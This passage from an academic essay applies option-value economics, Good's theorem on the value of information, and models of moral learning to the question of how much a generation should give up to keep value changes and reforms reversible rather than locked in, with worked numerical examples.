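Economists have also studied this problem in firms' investment decisions. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that firms can't recover most of what they invest, but can often wait for news about prices and costs. He and Avinash Dixit developed the idea in a 1994 book, comparing an opportunity to invest with a call option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that invests uses up its option, so it should count the option's value as a cost of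 investing.

Their measure, real option value, is the best a firm can do if it can wait and learn, minus the best it can do if the choice is now or never. In Traeger's notation:

real option value = max{V(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{V(1), Vⁿ(0)}

Dixit and Pindyck's basic case is a factory that makes one widget a year for ever. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the factory costs 1,000, a widget sells for 100 this year, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Next year the price will change permanently to either 150 or 50, with equal probability. If the firm builds now, its expected revenue is worth 1,100, so the net present value (NPV) is 100. If it waits a year, it will build only if the price rises, spending 1,000 on a factory that is then worth 1,650. Half the time it gains 650 and otherwise it gains nothing, for an average of 325, which is worth about 295 today. The real option value is therefore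 295 − 100 = 195. Building now passes the ordinary test of a positive NPV, but it gives up almost two-thirds of what the opportunity is worth.

Fisher argued in 1997 that real option value and QOV were equivalent, and that this gave environmental economists a "license" to borrow results from the much larger literature on investment. The factory example shows that the two aren't quite equivalent. If the firm waited a year without learning anything, it would expect to gain 100 a year late, which is worth about 91 today. QOV is therefore 295 − 91, or about 204, which is 9 more than real option value. The 9 is what the firm loses by delaying a project it expects to be profitable. QOV leaves this loss out because it compares two cases in which the firm waits, one with learning and one without.

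Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out the error in Fisher's proof. They split real option value into QOV and the value of postponing without learning anything, which is −9 in the factory example. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, partly defended Fisher. The two measures agree if a firm that expected to learn nothing would still wait, and would gain no more by waiting than by giving up the project. They differ if that firm would invest at once.

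Traeger's general formula covers all of these cases, and it comes down to the following:

| Case | Real option value |
|---|---|
| NPV is positive and waiting is better | QOV + SOV − NPV |
| NPV is positive and acting now is at least as good | 0 |
| NPV is zero or negative | QOV + SOV |

Real option value is the simpler guide to a decision. If it is positive, the planner waits. If it is zero, the planner acts now when NPV is positive and drops the project when NPV is negative. Traeger thinks QOV and SOV are more useful to someone who wants to see the trade-off, because they separate what the planner gains by learning from what the planner would lose by delaying without learning. That separation is usually more useful for value changes, since people who agree about the loss from delay may still disagree about whether anyone will learn anything.

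### What the information itself is worth

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that QOV differs from what decision theorists call the value of information, the most one should pay to find something out before choosing. QOV is the value of information to someone who has already decided to wait, whereas the ordinary value of information also allows for the possibility that an uninformed planner would have acted at once.

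In Traeger's second example, with a discount factor of 0.9, learning is worth 0.45 to a planner who will wait in any case. This is the quasi-option value (QOV). A planner who would otherwise build today loses 0.1 by waiting, so the information is worth only 0.35 to that planner. With a discount factor of 0.6, the planner should build now whether or not there is anything to learn, so the information is worth nothing, although QOV is still 0.30. QOV is never less than the ordinary value of information and is sometimes more.

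Hanemann's analysis also shows why waiting has an advantage. A planner who has preserved the land can act on new information about it, but one who has developed it cannot, so the information is worth QOV to the first planner and nothing to the second. If both could respond equally well, the two values would cancel, and the prospect of learning would be no reason to wait.

### When the choice is a matter of degree

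So far, the planner could only leave the land wild or develop all of it. With only those two options, the prospect of learning never justifies developing more in the first period. Hanemann found that this is no longer guaranteed when the planner can develop any fraction of the land. The value of information is positive when no land has been developed and zero when all of it has, but it doesn't have to decline steadily in between.

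Fisher and Krutilla recover the result for one common case. If the land divides into separate plots, and the benefits of developing one don't depend on what happens to the others, the planner can treat each plot as a yes-or-no choice. The prospect of learning then reduces the total area the planner should develop, or leaves it unchanged. They admit that the plots may well not be independent in practice.

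The economist Larry Epstein gave a counterexample in 1980. A firm buys machines before it knows the price of its product, and hires workers after learning it. If workers are a poor substitute for machines, a firm with few machines can't expand much when the price turns out to be high. Expecting to learn the price can therefore lead the firm to buy more machines now, even though it can't sell them later.

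Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that such cases are less damaging than they look. In their view, the prospect of learning should move a choice towards whatever level leaves the most freedom later, which need not be zero. They also reconsider a numerical example by Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont, in which learning leads to a less flexible choice. Freixas and Laffont had concluded that learning favours flexibility only if a certain mathematical condition holds. Narain and colleagues changed one of the benefit functions, and learning then favoured flexibility even though the condition still failed.

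Economists accept exceptions to the irreversibility effect, in which the prospect of learning more favors keeping options open, but they consider these exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect fails when people have a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning they are very reluctant to accept less in one period in return for more in another. It holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases.

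This affects how far the wilderness result carries over to laws and constitutions. A reformer can require a bare majority, a two-thirds majority or unanimous consent for repeal. Complete entrenchment destroys the value of later information, but a slightly higher hurdle might increase that value, for instance by keeping a law in force long enough for people to see the results. So the model supports keeping repeal possible, but it doesn't show that repeal should be as easy as possible.

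### What it takes for waiting to be worthwhile

In Traeger's second example, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0, and the case for waiting depends on the chance to learn which. If the project were certain to pay 2, its expected payoff would be the same, but the planner would learn nothing by waiting. QOV would be zero, and the planner should go ahead.

The planner must also be unable to undo the project cheaply, because the case for waiting weakens as a project becomes easier to reverse. Suppose a planner who builds now can recover the whole cost if the project fails. Building now is then worth 1 + β/2 and waiting is worth 3β/2, so building now is better for any discount factor β below 1. The planner can start early and still correct a mistake. If the planner can recover only half the cost, waiting is better when β is above 0.8, compared with 2/3 when nothing is recoverable.

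Waiting makes sense only if the information arrives while the planner can still use it, and soon enough to justify the delay. The opportunity also has to last. If there is a one-in-three chance that it will disappear during the wait, the value of waiting falls from 3β/2 to β, which is always less than the 1 the planner gets by acting now. The model also assumes that waiting itself causes no irreversible harm, and that the news arrives even if nobody builds, which isn't true when drilling is the only way to find oil.

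Finally, the information must be able to change the decision. Suppose the project pays 4 or 1.5 instead of 4 or 0. The payoff is still very uncertain, but even the lower one exceeds the cost, so the planner would build in either case and QOV is zero. It is also zero if neither payoff would cover the cost. Graham-Tomasi shows the same in a much more general model, where the prospect of better information favours flexibility only if some of the possible news is good and some is bad.

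Traeger's planner learns the truth for certain, but the same reasoning applies to imperfect evidence. If the planner in the original example will see only a test result that is right four times out of five, the project has an expected net gain of 2.2 after a good result and an expected loss of 0.2 after a bad one, so the planner will build only if the result is good. QOV falls from 0.5β to 0.1β, and waiting is better only if β is above about 0.91. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the planner should wait at most a little over three years, instead of almost fourteen. If the test is right less than three times out of four, it has no value, because the planner would build even after a bad result.

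## What changes when the uncertainty is about values

The planners in these models are unsure about facts, such as whether the price of widgets will rise, while a generation deciding whether to entrench a reform may be unsure about values. The algebra covers both because Traeger's θ can stand for any unknown, including a moral one. But quasi-option value (QOV), the gain from being able to use later information, is zero unless that information could change a decision. So QOV applies to moral uncertainty only if people can learn about values and what they learn could change which option is best.

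### Rescaling a value and reversing it

Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, built the closest economic model. A society has a fixed stock of a resource, such as oil, that it can use only once. Using c units a year gives utility u(c), and each extra unit in the same year adds less than the one before. At some unknown date, utility changes permanently, either to (1 + α)u(c), with probability q, or to (1 − β)u(c), with probability 1 − q. This might happen because a new generation has different tastes or someone discovers a medical use for the resource. A planner maximizes expected utility, discounted to the present.

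The average factor is Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β). Beltratti and colleagues call the uncertainty symmetric when Γ = 1, for instance when utility has a one-in-three chance of doubling and a two-in-three chance of halving. Their Proposition 1 is that under symmetric uncertainty, the best consumption path is the same as if preferences were certain not to change. So the chance that later people will care twice as much about the resource is no reason to save more of it for them if the chance that they will care less offsets it.

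This is partly because the planner is risk-neutral about which factor will apply, so only the average counts, and partly because rescaling utility doesn't change the best way to use what is left. If utility doubles, it doubles in every remaining year, so the planner should divide the remaining stock between those years just as before. Let W(S) be the maximum utility from a stock S under the original preferences. The new maximum is (1 + α)W(S) or (1 − β)W(S), and the same consumption path achieves it in either case. Learning which factor applies doesn't change any decision, so QOV is zero.

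QOV is zero even if the average factor isn't 1. Suppose doubling and halving are equally likely, so that Γ = 1.25. The planner should then save more, because the resource will on average be worth more later, but should save the same amount whether or not they will find out which factor applied.

An earlier discussion paper, *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992), found that uncertainty about future preferences can provide powerful motives for conservation. In the 1998 model, uncertainty alone doesn't give people a motive to conserve if they value only what they consume. They must also expect later generations to value the resource more on average.

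The results change when people also value the stock itself, as they might value a standing forest as well as its timber. Utility is now u(c) + v(S), and only v, the value of the standing forest, goes up or down at the unknown date. If preferences were certain never to change, the planner would stop cutting when

δu′(0) = v′(S)

Here δ is the discount rate, u′(0) is the value of the first unit of timber in a year, and v′(S) is the yearly value of one more unit of standing forest. The planner should stop cutting sooner if v rises and cut more if it falls, so learning the new value changes what the planner does.

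While still in doubt, the planner should stop at a stock between the levels that the high and low values of v would justify. This may be more or less forest than the planner would keep if preferences were certain not to change, and it is less if v is unlikely to increase. Beltratti and colleagues suspect, but couldn't prove, that uncertainty favours conservation more strongly here than in the oil case, because people who turn out not to care about the forest can still use the timber.

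They don't consider a change that reverses a value. If β were greater than 1, using the oil would become harmful, and the best plan would then be to leave the rest in the ground. The planner would want to know this, and the prospect of finding out would be a reason to use less oil beforehand.

The same difference applies to reforms. Suppose a generation is 80 percent sure of its reform, which is worth +1 unit a year if right and −1 if wrong. The expected value is 0.6 a year. If later people learn the truth and repeal a wrong reform, the expected value rises to 0.8 for each year after they learn. Now suppose the reform is certainly good, with an 80 percent chance of being worth 0.7 a year and a 20 percent chance of being worth 0.2. The expected value is again 0.6, but learning the truth adds nothing, because people would keep the reform either way.

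So a possible error of sign creates option value, as long as people can discover the error and act on it. An error of size creates it only if it changes how the options compare. The wild valley in the earlier example was never harmful, but the planner needed to know whether it was worth more than development. Similarly, people who adopt a good reform that would block a better one need to know how good each is.

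### Free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can't lower the expected utility of a rational decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds a similar argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson and mentions an unpublished one by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey.

In Good's proof, someone has to choose an act Aⱼ without knowing which hypothesis Hᵢ is true. If Hᵢ is true, the act has utility uᵢⱼ. Choosing at once is worth

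maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ)uᵢⱼ

If the person can first make an observation, with possible results Eₖ, the expected utility is

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ)P(Eₖ | Hᵢ)uᵢⱼ

As in Traeger's comparison of waiting with and without learning, choosing after the result is known is at least as good as choosing before, and it is better unless the same act would be best whatever the result.

The hypotheses could be moral, such as that the social harms of drinking outweigh the right to drink. Suppose the generation that is 80 percent sure of its reform will later get evidence that is correct nine times out of ten. If it keeps the reform after favourable evidence and repeals it after unfavourable evidence, it can expect 0.70 units a year instead of 0.60. If the evidence is correct only seven times out of ten, the generation should still be 63 percent sure of the reform after unfavourable evidence. The evidence then has no value,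 because the generation would keep the reform whatever it learned.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms states the proof's assumptions. The observation must not spoil the choice. Costello breaks this condition in an Abbott and Costello film when he lights a match to check that it is dry. The person must also expect to respond properly to the evidence. Skyrms describes two people who don't meet this condition and so should not expect to gain from an experiment. One is a prisoner whose captor is about to insert a "mindworm" that will make the prisoner believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. The other is a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusions and then picks the worst act. Without conditions like these, the claim that free information never hurts is "clearly false", as Schwarz writes in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*.

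Skyrms also extends the theorem to people who learn only by thinking, which matters for ethics because a moral argument may contain no new observation. The main condition is that they trust their thinking. Suppose someone is now 80 percent sure that a reform is good. If they imagine that careful thought will leave them only 30 percent sure, they must regard 30 percent as the right degree of confidence in that case. They don't meet the condition if they would instead conclude that their thinking had gone wrong.

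### Refining one's values

Good's theorem assumes that the person's options and utilities are settled. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a similar result for people who are still working out what they value. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange they have found. They can fight over it or divide it, and at first any gain for one seems to be a loss for the other. On reflection, the arborist realises that she mainly wants the seeds, and the baker that he mainly wants the rind for its zest. They can then choose, from the divisions that were always available, the one that suits them both.

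In the simplest version of the model, a person splits an act A into two more specific acts, B₁ and B₂. The person doesn't yet know what utilities, u₁ and u₂, they will give to the two versions, or what probability, w, they will give to B₁ if they do A. London and Mohseni impose two conditions. The first is a reflection principle:

U₀(A) = E[wu₁ + (1 − w)u₂]

The utility the person gives A now, U₀(A), must equal the average utility they expect to give A after refinement. Someone who expects to think worse of A after reflection should already think worse of it. The other condition, called refinement uncertainty, is that the person thinks there is some chance that u₁ and u₂ will differ.

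If A is at least as good as any other option the person has now, these conditions guarantee a strictly positive expected gain from refining it first, because the better of two versions is worth more than any average of them unless they are worth the same. Suppose a legislator is considering a ban on drink, which could mean a ban on saloons or a ban on all alcohol, and expects one version to turn out to be worth 9 units and the other 3. If an unspecified "ban" is equally likely to result in either version, its expected value is 6, but a legislator who first works out which version is better can choose it and get 9.

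Refining can also resolve a dilemma. If a ban on drink is better for public health but worse for liberty, a ban on saloons alone might be better on both counts than either a full ban or no ban. London and Mohseni prove that refining has some chance of revealing such an option if the person's uncertainty allows for one. Someone who finds one doesn't need to decide how to weigh health against liberty.

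But refining takes time. London and Mohseni also consider the case in which each refinement brings a fixed loss and a smaller expected gain than the one before. The person should keep refining while the next refinement's expected gain is larger than the loss, and then act. This supports thinking before an irreversible step, but only for a limited time.

The proof also assumes that the person who refines can choose either version once they have told them apart, that they will choose the better one, and that they accept their refined values as the right standard. London and Mohseni say explicitly that they mean a more precise statement of commitments a person already endorses, and that they set aside experiences that transform someone's preferences.

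This limits how much the theorem helps with moral sign errors. A eugenicist who thought harder about how to improve human heredity might realise that the aim conflicted with other things they cared about. But they might only find a more efficient sterilisation programme, which would count as a gain by their own refined values. The theorem shows that people should expect to serve their own values better if they reflect. Whether reflection also brings those values closer to being right depends on what people reflect on, and whether that is evidence about what is right.

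### What could count as moral evidence

An argument can be evidence if it shows people that something they already believe has consequences they had overlooked. Skyrms's extension of Good's theorem covers this case, provided they have reason to think that good arguments persuade them more often than bad ones do. Consistency is a related test. Someone who supports compulsory sterilisation for strangers but would never accept it for their own family, under the same conditions, has made a mistake. The inconsistency doesn't show where the mistake is, though, and they could become consistent by accepting sterilisation for their family too.

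Experience can teach people things they couldn't have worked out beforehand. Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues start *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge* from the idea that discovering a new kind of experience can teach someone what it is like. A legislator might know how many people a law will affect but have little idea how it feels to live under it, and so have to guess when judging how much the law matters.

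The people who do know are often the people affected, so their testimony is evidence too, though it is better evidence on some questions than on others. *local trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares experts to a national weather service, whose forecasts people should use to decide whether to take an umbrella but not which shares to buy. Similarly, people whom a state has sterilised know better than its legislators what the law has done to them, even if they know no more about heredity.

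Trusting people on a question doesn't require agreeing with them exactly. In the post's example, someone thinks there is a 40 percent chance of rain, then hears that a forecaster puts it at 75 percent. They know she is slightly overconfident, so they settle on 70. They would still do better to let her decide whether they take an umbrella than to rely on their original estimate. Those affected by a reform might likewise overstate the harm and still be better judges of it than the reformers.

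Arguments and testimony can teach people about values only if they are evidence of moral facts or of what people would endorse after reflection. If neither standard exists, moral opinions can change but can't improve, and the only QOV left comes from learning about non-moral facts.

Even with a standard, it is hard to say how reliable the evidence is. We can check a forecaster's record against the weather, but we have no independent list of moral truths to check against the arguments people have found convincing. The economists who recommended eugenics in their textbooks presumably thought they had good arguments. So any figure for the reliability of moral evidence, including the nine times out of ten used above, is itself partly a moral judgement.

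### Learning by waiting and learning by trying

People would get some of this evidence even without adopting a reform. They can keep arguing about it, or watch another country try it. But nobody can experience life under a reform, or testify about it, until somebody has adopted it.

Economists have studied the same problem in land use. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) distinguishes information that may arrive whatever the planner does from information that the planner can get only by developing some of the land. For example, an oil company is more likely to find out whether there is oil if it drills deeper. The waiting value is the gain from the chance that information will arrive by itself, compared with no chance of learning. The testing value is the further gain from also being able to learn by developing.

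Suppose, with invented numbers, that preserving a whole area costs 5 units now. In the next period, preserving it will be either 100 units better than developing it or 200 units worse, with equal probability. The planner has a 20 percent chance of learning in time which it will be. Development can raise that chance by up to 40 percentage points, in proportion to the share of the land that the planner develops. The table also gives results for a preservation cost of 20 units.

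| | Preservation costs 5 | Preservation costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Share to preserve if information can only arrive by itself | 100% | 0% |
| Share to preserve if development also brings information | 62.5% | 25% |
| Waiting value | 5 | 0 |
| Testing value | 2.8 | 1.25 |

If information can only arrive by itself, the planner should preserve either everything or nothing. If development also brings information, the planner should develop part of the land and keep the rest in case the news favours preservation. This means developing more than the planner otherwise would when preservation is cheap, and less when it is expensive. Attanasi and Montesano find that the testing value is higher when information is more likely to arrive by itself.

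In this model, testing development means giving up the option not to develop, because development is permanent. But a society can often repeal a reform after trying it, so it may be able to learn from the reform while keeping the option to do without it. This is the main argument for provisional adoption.

The reform discussed earlier has an 80 percent chance of being right. Over 100 years, it is worth +1 a year if it is right and −1 a year if it is wrong. In cases where people learn the truth, we assume they do so after ten years and act on it.

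| Plan | First 10 years | Next 90 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrench the reform at once | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Wait ten years, learn nothing, then entrench | 0 | 54 | 54 |
| Wait ten years and learn the truth anyway | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| Adopt provisionally and learn the truth | 6 | 72 | 78 |

Provisional adoption beats delay by 6 units even if people learn equally from both, because the reform is probably doing good in the meantime. If people learn only from the trial, the difference is 24 units. The example leaves out the risk that later people will repeal a good reform.

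A trial can be worthwhile even for people who think a reform is probably wrong. If they give it a 40 percent chance of being right, they expect to lose 2 units over the ten-year trial. But they also have a 40 percent chance of discovering that the reform is worth keeping for the next 90 years, and that chance is worth 36 units. If they waited and learned nothing, they would never adopt it.

That calculation makes it too easy to justify a trial because it assumes that repeal stops the harm. Repealing compulsory sterilisation would not have stopped the harm to people already sterilised. Where a trial does lasting harm, delay keeps open options that provisional adoption would close. Those who run the trial also need to count the harm to its subjects, who may not have consented.

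Small trials limit the harm, but people may learn less from them. State prohibition laws before the Eighteenth Amendment let people see how a ban worked, but a dry state whose neighbours still sold alcohol was poor evidence of what a national ban would do.

A trial may also change the people who judge it. After ten years under a rule, they may approve of it because they have seen that it works, or merely because they are used to it. Getting used to a rule is closer to Skyrms's mindworm than to an experiment, because it can move opinion the same way whether the rule is good or bad.

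### If later opinion is different but no better

The same problem arises without any trial. Later people may disagree with the generation that adopted a reform because they know more, or because tastes, interests or propaganda have changed. The model of Beltratti and colleagues doesn't distinguish a change of taste from a medical discovery, since both have the same effect on utility, but the difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to avoid moral mistakes.

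One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the present generation would want later people to decide for it. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines deferring to someone as preferring that any decision rest on their opinions instead of your own. The paper proves that this amounts to a condition called Total Trust. Under Total Trust, if you learn that the other person's estimate of any quantity is at least t, for any number t, your own estimate should be at least t as well. The other person doesn't have to be certain of their own reliability.

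Dorst and colleagues also describe an "anti-expert", who gives an 80 percent probability to whichever of two possibilities is false. Someone who has no idea which is true should still refuse to let the anti-expert bet for them, because the bet would always lose. Later opinion is unlikely to be that bad, but deferring to it could still be a mistake.

Suppose the present generation's reform is worth +1 a year if it is right, −1 if it is wrong, and 0 if it is repealed. Let p be the chance that the reform is right, and r the chance that later people will judge it correctly, whether it is good or bad. Keeping the reform regardless is worth 2p − 1 a year, and letting later people decide whether to keep it is worth p + r − 1. So the present generation should want them to decide only if r is greater than p. At 80 percent confidence (p = 0.8), the figures are as follows.

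| Chance that later people judge correctly | Value per year if they decide | Value per year if the reform stays regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If later opinion is right only 50 percent of the time, the power to repeal the reform halves its value. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the loss arises from people acting on their opinion even when it is less reliable than the judgement they inherited. If they weighed weak evidence properly, they would keep the reform and lose nothing.

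Later people who kept today's evidence, added to it and reasoned well should be at least as reliable as people today, so the objection matters only to the extent that opinion changes in some other way. The objection also depends on p being accurate. If people who feel 80 percent sure of their reforms are right only 60 percent of the time, later people need to be right only slightly more often than that to be worth deferring to.

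Suppose a generation is 80 percent sure that its reform is right but can foresee that in 50 years everyone will be only 30 percent sure. *Superconditioning* (2024) proves that a shift in someone's probabilities can be represented as learning from evidence only if the earlier and later probabilities satisfy a general form of the reflection principle. This requires today's confidence to be an average of the levels that people might later reach. If those levels are all 30 percent, the average can't be 80. So the generation should either lower its confidence now, because it expects its descendants to have good reasons, or not regard the coming change as learning. *Learning experiences and the value of knowledge* (2014) explores the idea that a change of opinion counts as learning only if it doesn't foreseeably lead to harmful decisions. By that test, a generation that expects the change to make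 its descendants' decisions worse shouldn't regard it as learning.

If later opinion will be merely different, the present generation may still want to leave later people free to choose. Later people will have to live with the reform, and their wishes may matter in their own right, as they do to the planner in Beltratti and colleagues' model. But respect for those wishes has to be weighed against the interests of those whom a repeal would hurt. For example, few people would have wanted to make the Thirteenth Amendment easy to repeal out of respect for the wishes of future slaveholders.

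People usually can't be sure in advance which kind of change is coming. Suppose a generation thinks later opinion is equally likely to be 90 percent reliable or no better than a coin toss. On average it is 70 percent reliable, so a generation that is 80 percent confident in its reform should keep the decision for itself. But if it could let later people decide only when they were well informed, the reform would be worth 0.65 a year, compared with 0.60 if it were made permanent.

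## How large the discount on permanence should be

How much a generation should give up to keep a value change reversible depends on how sure it is now, how reliable later judgement will be, and how bad a mistake would be. A simple model shows how these factors combine. The model and its numbers are hypothetical and don't come from the works named below.

Suppose a value change does 1 unit of good a year if it is right and 1 unit of harm a year if it is wrong. Its supporters think it is right with probability p, where p is more than one half. They can lock it in for 1,000 years or adopt it provisionally, with a single public review in year 50. The review reaches the correct verdict with probability q, whether the change is right or wrong. People then weigh the verdict against what they already believed, and repeal the change if they now expect it to do more harm than good. Otherwise it lasts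 for the remaining 950 years. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) uses the same sequence of commitment, information and possible revision to define the value of a commitment's flexibility.

### One review in year 50

Locking in the change is worth 1,000(2p − 1). Provisional adoption is worth the same per year for the first 50 years. If people then follow the verdict, the change survives when it is right and the review approves it, which has probability pq, and also when it is wrong and the review approves it by mistake, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Each later year is therefore worth pq − (1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to p + q − 1. If people keep the change whatever the verdict, each later year is worth 2p − 1, as before. They choose the better policy, so provisional adoption is worth

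50(2p − 1) + 950 × max(2p − 1, p + q − 1)

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, the reviewed change is worth 20 + 475 = 495, compared with 400 for locking in. The supporters should be willing to give up as much as 95 units to keep the review. This maximum is 19 percent of the reviewed change's value, and that percentage is the discount on permanence. The table shows the discount in brackets.

| Chance the change is right | Locked in | Review correct 80% of the time | Review correct 95% of the time | Perfect review |
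|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 337.5 (70%) | 480 (79%) | 527.5 (81%) |
| 70% | 400 | 495 (19%) | 637.5 (37%) | 685 (42%) |
| 80% | 600 | 600 (0%) | 742.5 (19%) | 790 (24%) |
| 90% | 800 | 800 (0%) | 847.5 (6%) | 895 (11%) |

The 95 units come from a difference in how long right and wrong changes last. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, a right change lasts 810 years on average without lock-in, and a wrong one lasts 240. Locking in would add an expected 361 years to the life of the change, 133 for a right change and 228 for a wrong one. Under the definition that MacAskill and colleagues use for uncertain cases, the significance of locking in is −95/361, or about −0.26 a year. The change has an expected value of +0.4 a year, but the years added by locking it in do harm on average.

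In Traeger's terms, the 95 units are both the quasi-option value and the real option value of not locking in yet. The two differed in the factory example because the firm lost income while it waited. Here the change is already in effect before the review, so postponing the lock-in sacrifices no benefit.

### When a review is worth having

Supporters who are 90 percent sure that a change is right gain nothing from a review that is correct 80 percent of the time. The review would reject the change in 26 cases out of 100, wrongly in 18 and rightly in 8. Even after a rejection, there is a 0.69 chance that the change is right, so people should keep it. If they repealed it anyway, provisional adoption would be worth 705, 95 less than locking in.

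With equal stakes, the review has value only if q is greater than p, the same condition as for letting later people decide. A review that approved every change would be correct with probability p, the probability that the change was right, but it would add nothing because it would never alter a decision. A more accurate review adds q − p units for each year after the review.

Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to order a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains Pauker and Kassirer's method for making this decision. Above a certain probability of disease, called the test-treatment threshold, a doctor should treat the patient without testing, because even a negative result would leave the disease likely enough to treat. If treating a sick patient does as much good as treating a healthy one does harm,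 and the test is equally accurate for both, the threshold equals the test's accuracy. This is the model's condition that q must exceed p.

There is also a lower threshold, 1 − q in the model, below which even a positive result shouldn't lead to treatment. A review that is correct 80 percent of the time can therefore affect the decision only if people are between 20 and 80 percent sure of the change when it takes place.

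### Unequal stakes

Now suppose a wrong change does h units of harm a year, while a right one still does 1 unit of good. Following the verdict saves h units a year whenever the review catches a mistake, and loses 1 unit a year whenever it rejects a right change. The expected gain for each year after the review is

h(1 − p)q − p(1 − q)

This is positive only if q is greater than p/(p + h(1 − p)). The next table shows what happens when supporters are 90 percent sure.

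| Harm per year if wrong | Locked in | Review correct 80% of the time | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 (0%) | 895 (11%) |
| 2 | 700 | 700 (0%) | 890 (21%) |
| 5 | 400 | 609 (34%) | 875 (54%) |
| 8 | 100 | 537 (81%) | 860 (88%) |

When a mistake is five times as bad as a success is good, a review needs to be correct only 64 percent of the time to be useful. If the review goes against the change, the change is still 69 percent likely to be right, but its expected value has fallen to about −0.85 a year, so people should repeal it even though they believe it is probably right. If the harm is more than nine times the good, even supporters who are 90 percent sure the change is right shouldn't lock it in.

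In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill and colleagues give an example with much more lopsided stakes. The head of a charitable foundation has $10 million to spend on either mosquito nets or campaigns to free hens from cages. She is 99 percent sure that freeing hens has no moral value, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the campaigns would do 38 times as much good as the nets. She should still spend up to 27 percent of her budget to learn for certain which view is right. If consulting moral philosophy would lead her to the correct answer only 90 percent of the time, it is worth about 19 percent of the budget. At 75 percent reliability it is worth about 3 percent, and at 70 percent, nothing.

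The formula above gives the point at which the evidence stops having value. Choosing the nets gives up 37 times as much if hens matter as it gains if they don't, so h is 37. Her confidence, p, is 0.99. The threshold for q is then about 73 percent, far below her confidence. MacAskill and colleagues invented her probabilities, and the result depends heavily on them, but the example shows that someone can be nearly certain and still have good reason to pay for fairly unreliable moral evidence.

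Unequal stakes can also favour permanence. If keeping a wrong change would do little harm, but repealing a right one would be a disaster, h is less than 1. With h = 0.2 and 90 percent confidence in the change, a review would have to be correct about 98 percent of the time to be worth having. Most people would put the abolition of slavery in this category, though they are far more than 90 percent sure that it was right.

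Doctors' decisions show how strongly stakes can affect the use of evidence. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study that used hypothetical cases to find out when South African clinicians would test or treat patients with HIV who might also have tuberculosis. The test-treatment threshold was 97 percent for stable hospital patients and 23 percent for unstable ones, who might die without treatment. So a doctor who thought there was a 50 percent chance of tuberculosis would let the test decide for a stable patient but treat an unstable one whatever the result.

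People may disagree about h even when they agree about the consequences. Calculations based on the harms of tuberculosis and its treatment imply that doctors should treat when the probability of disease is only 2 or 3 percent, but most doctors say they would want it to be at least 20 to 50 percent. de Rooij and colleagues suggest that one reason is that doctors give more weight to a death they cause by treating than to a death they fail to prevent. Reformers who thought the same way would set h higher for harm their change caused, and so would give up more for a review. Whether they should is a moral question, so moral uncertainty affects h as well as p.

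### Longer-lasting and more significant changes

A longer duration multiplies the expected value of a change and, if people can learn, also gives them more years to benefit from what they learn. Suppose the change lasts T years and does s units of good or harm a year. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, the review is worth 0.1 × s × (T − 50). If T rises from 100 to 200 and s from 1 to 2, the value of the review rises from 5 units to 30.

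The discount doesn't depend on s, because changing s scales the value of both plans equally. A longer duration raises the discount at first, because the years before the review become a smaller part of the total, but then the discount levels off. The table uses s = 1.

| Duration in years | Value if locked in | Price worth paying for the review | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| 100 | 40 | 5 | 11% |
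| 200 | 80 | 15 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 95 | 19.2% |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 995 | 19.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 99,995 | 20.0% |

Whether a very long duration justifies a sacrifice for reversibility depends on whether the loss is fixed or grows with the duration. A one-off loss of 200 units is too much if the change will last 1,000 years, but well worth accepting if it will last 10,000. Now suppose that keeping the change reversible makes it only three-quarters as strong, for good or ill, for as long as it lasts. That loss grows with the duration, and it is more than the review is worth at 1,000 years and still at a million. Someone who argues that any sacrifice is justified because the stakes are astronomical has overlooked losses that grow with the duration.

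The best time for a review can also depend on how long the change lasts. Suppose a review would be correct 72 percent of the time in year 10, 80 percent in year 50 and 90 percent in year 200. If the change lasts 300 years, it is best to review it in year 50, which adds 25 units. If it lasts 1,000 years, it is best to wait until year 200, which adds 160. A longer-lasting change gives people more reason to wait for good evidence, even though a mistake does harm in the meantime.

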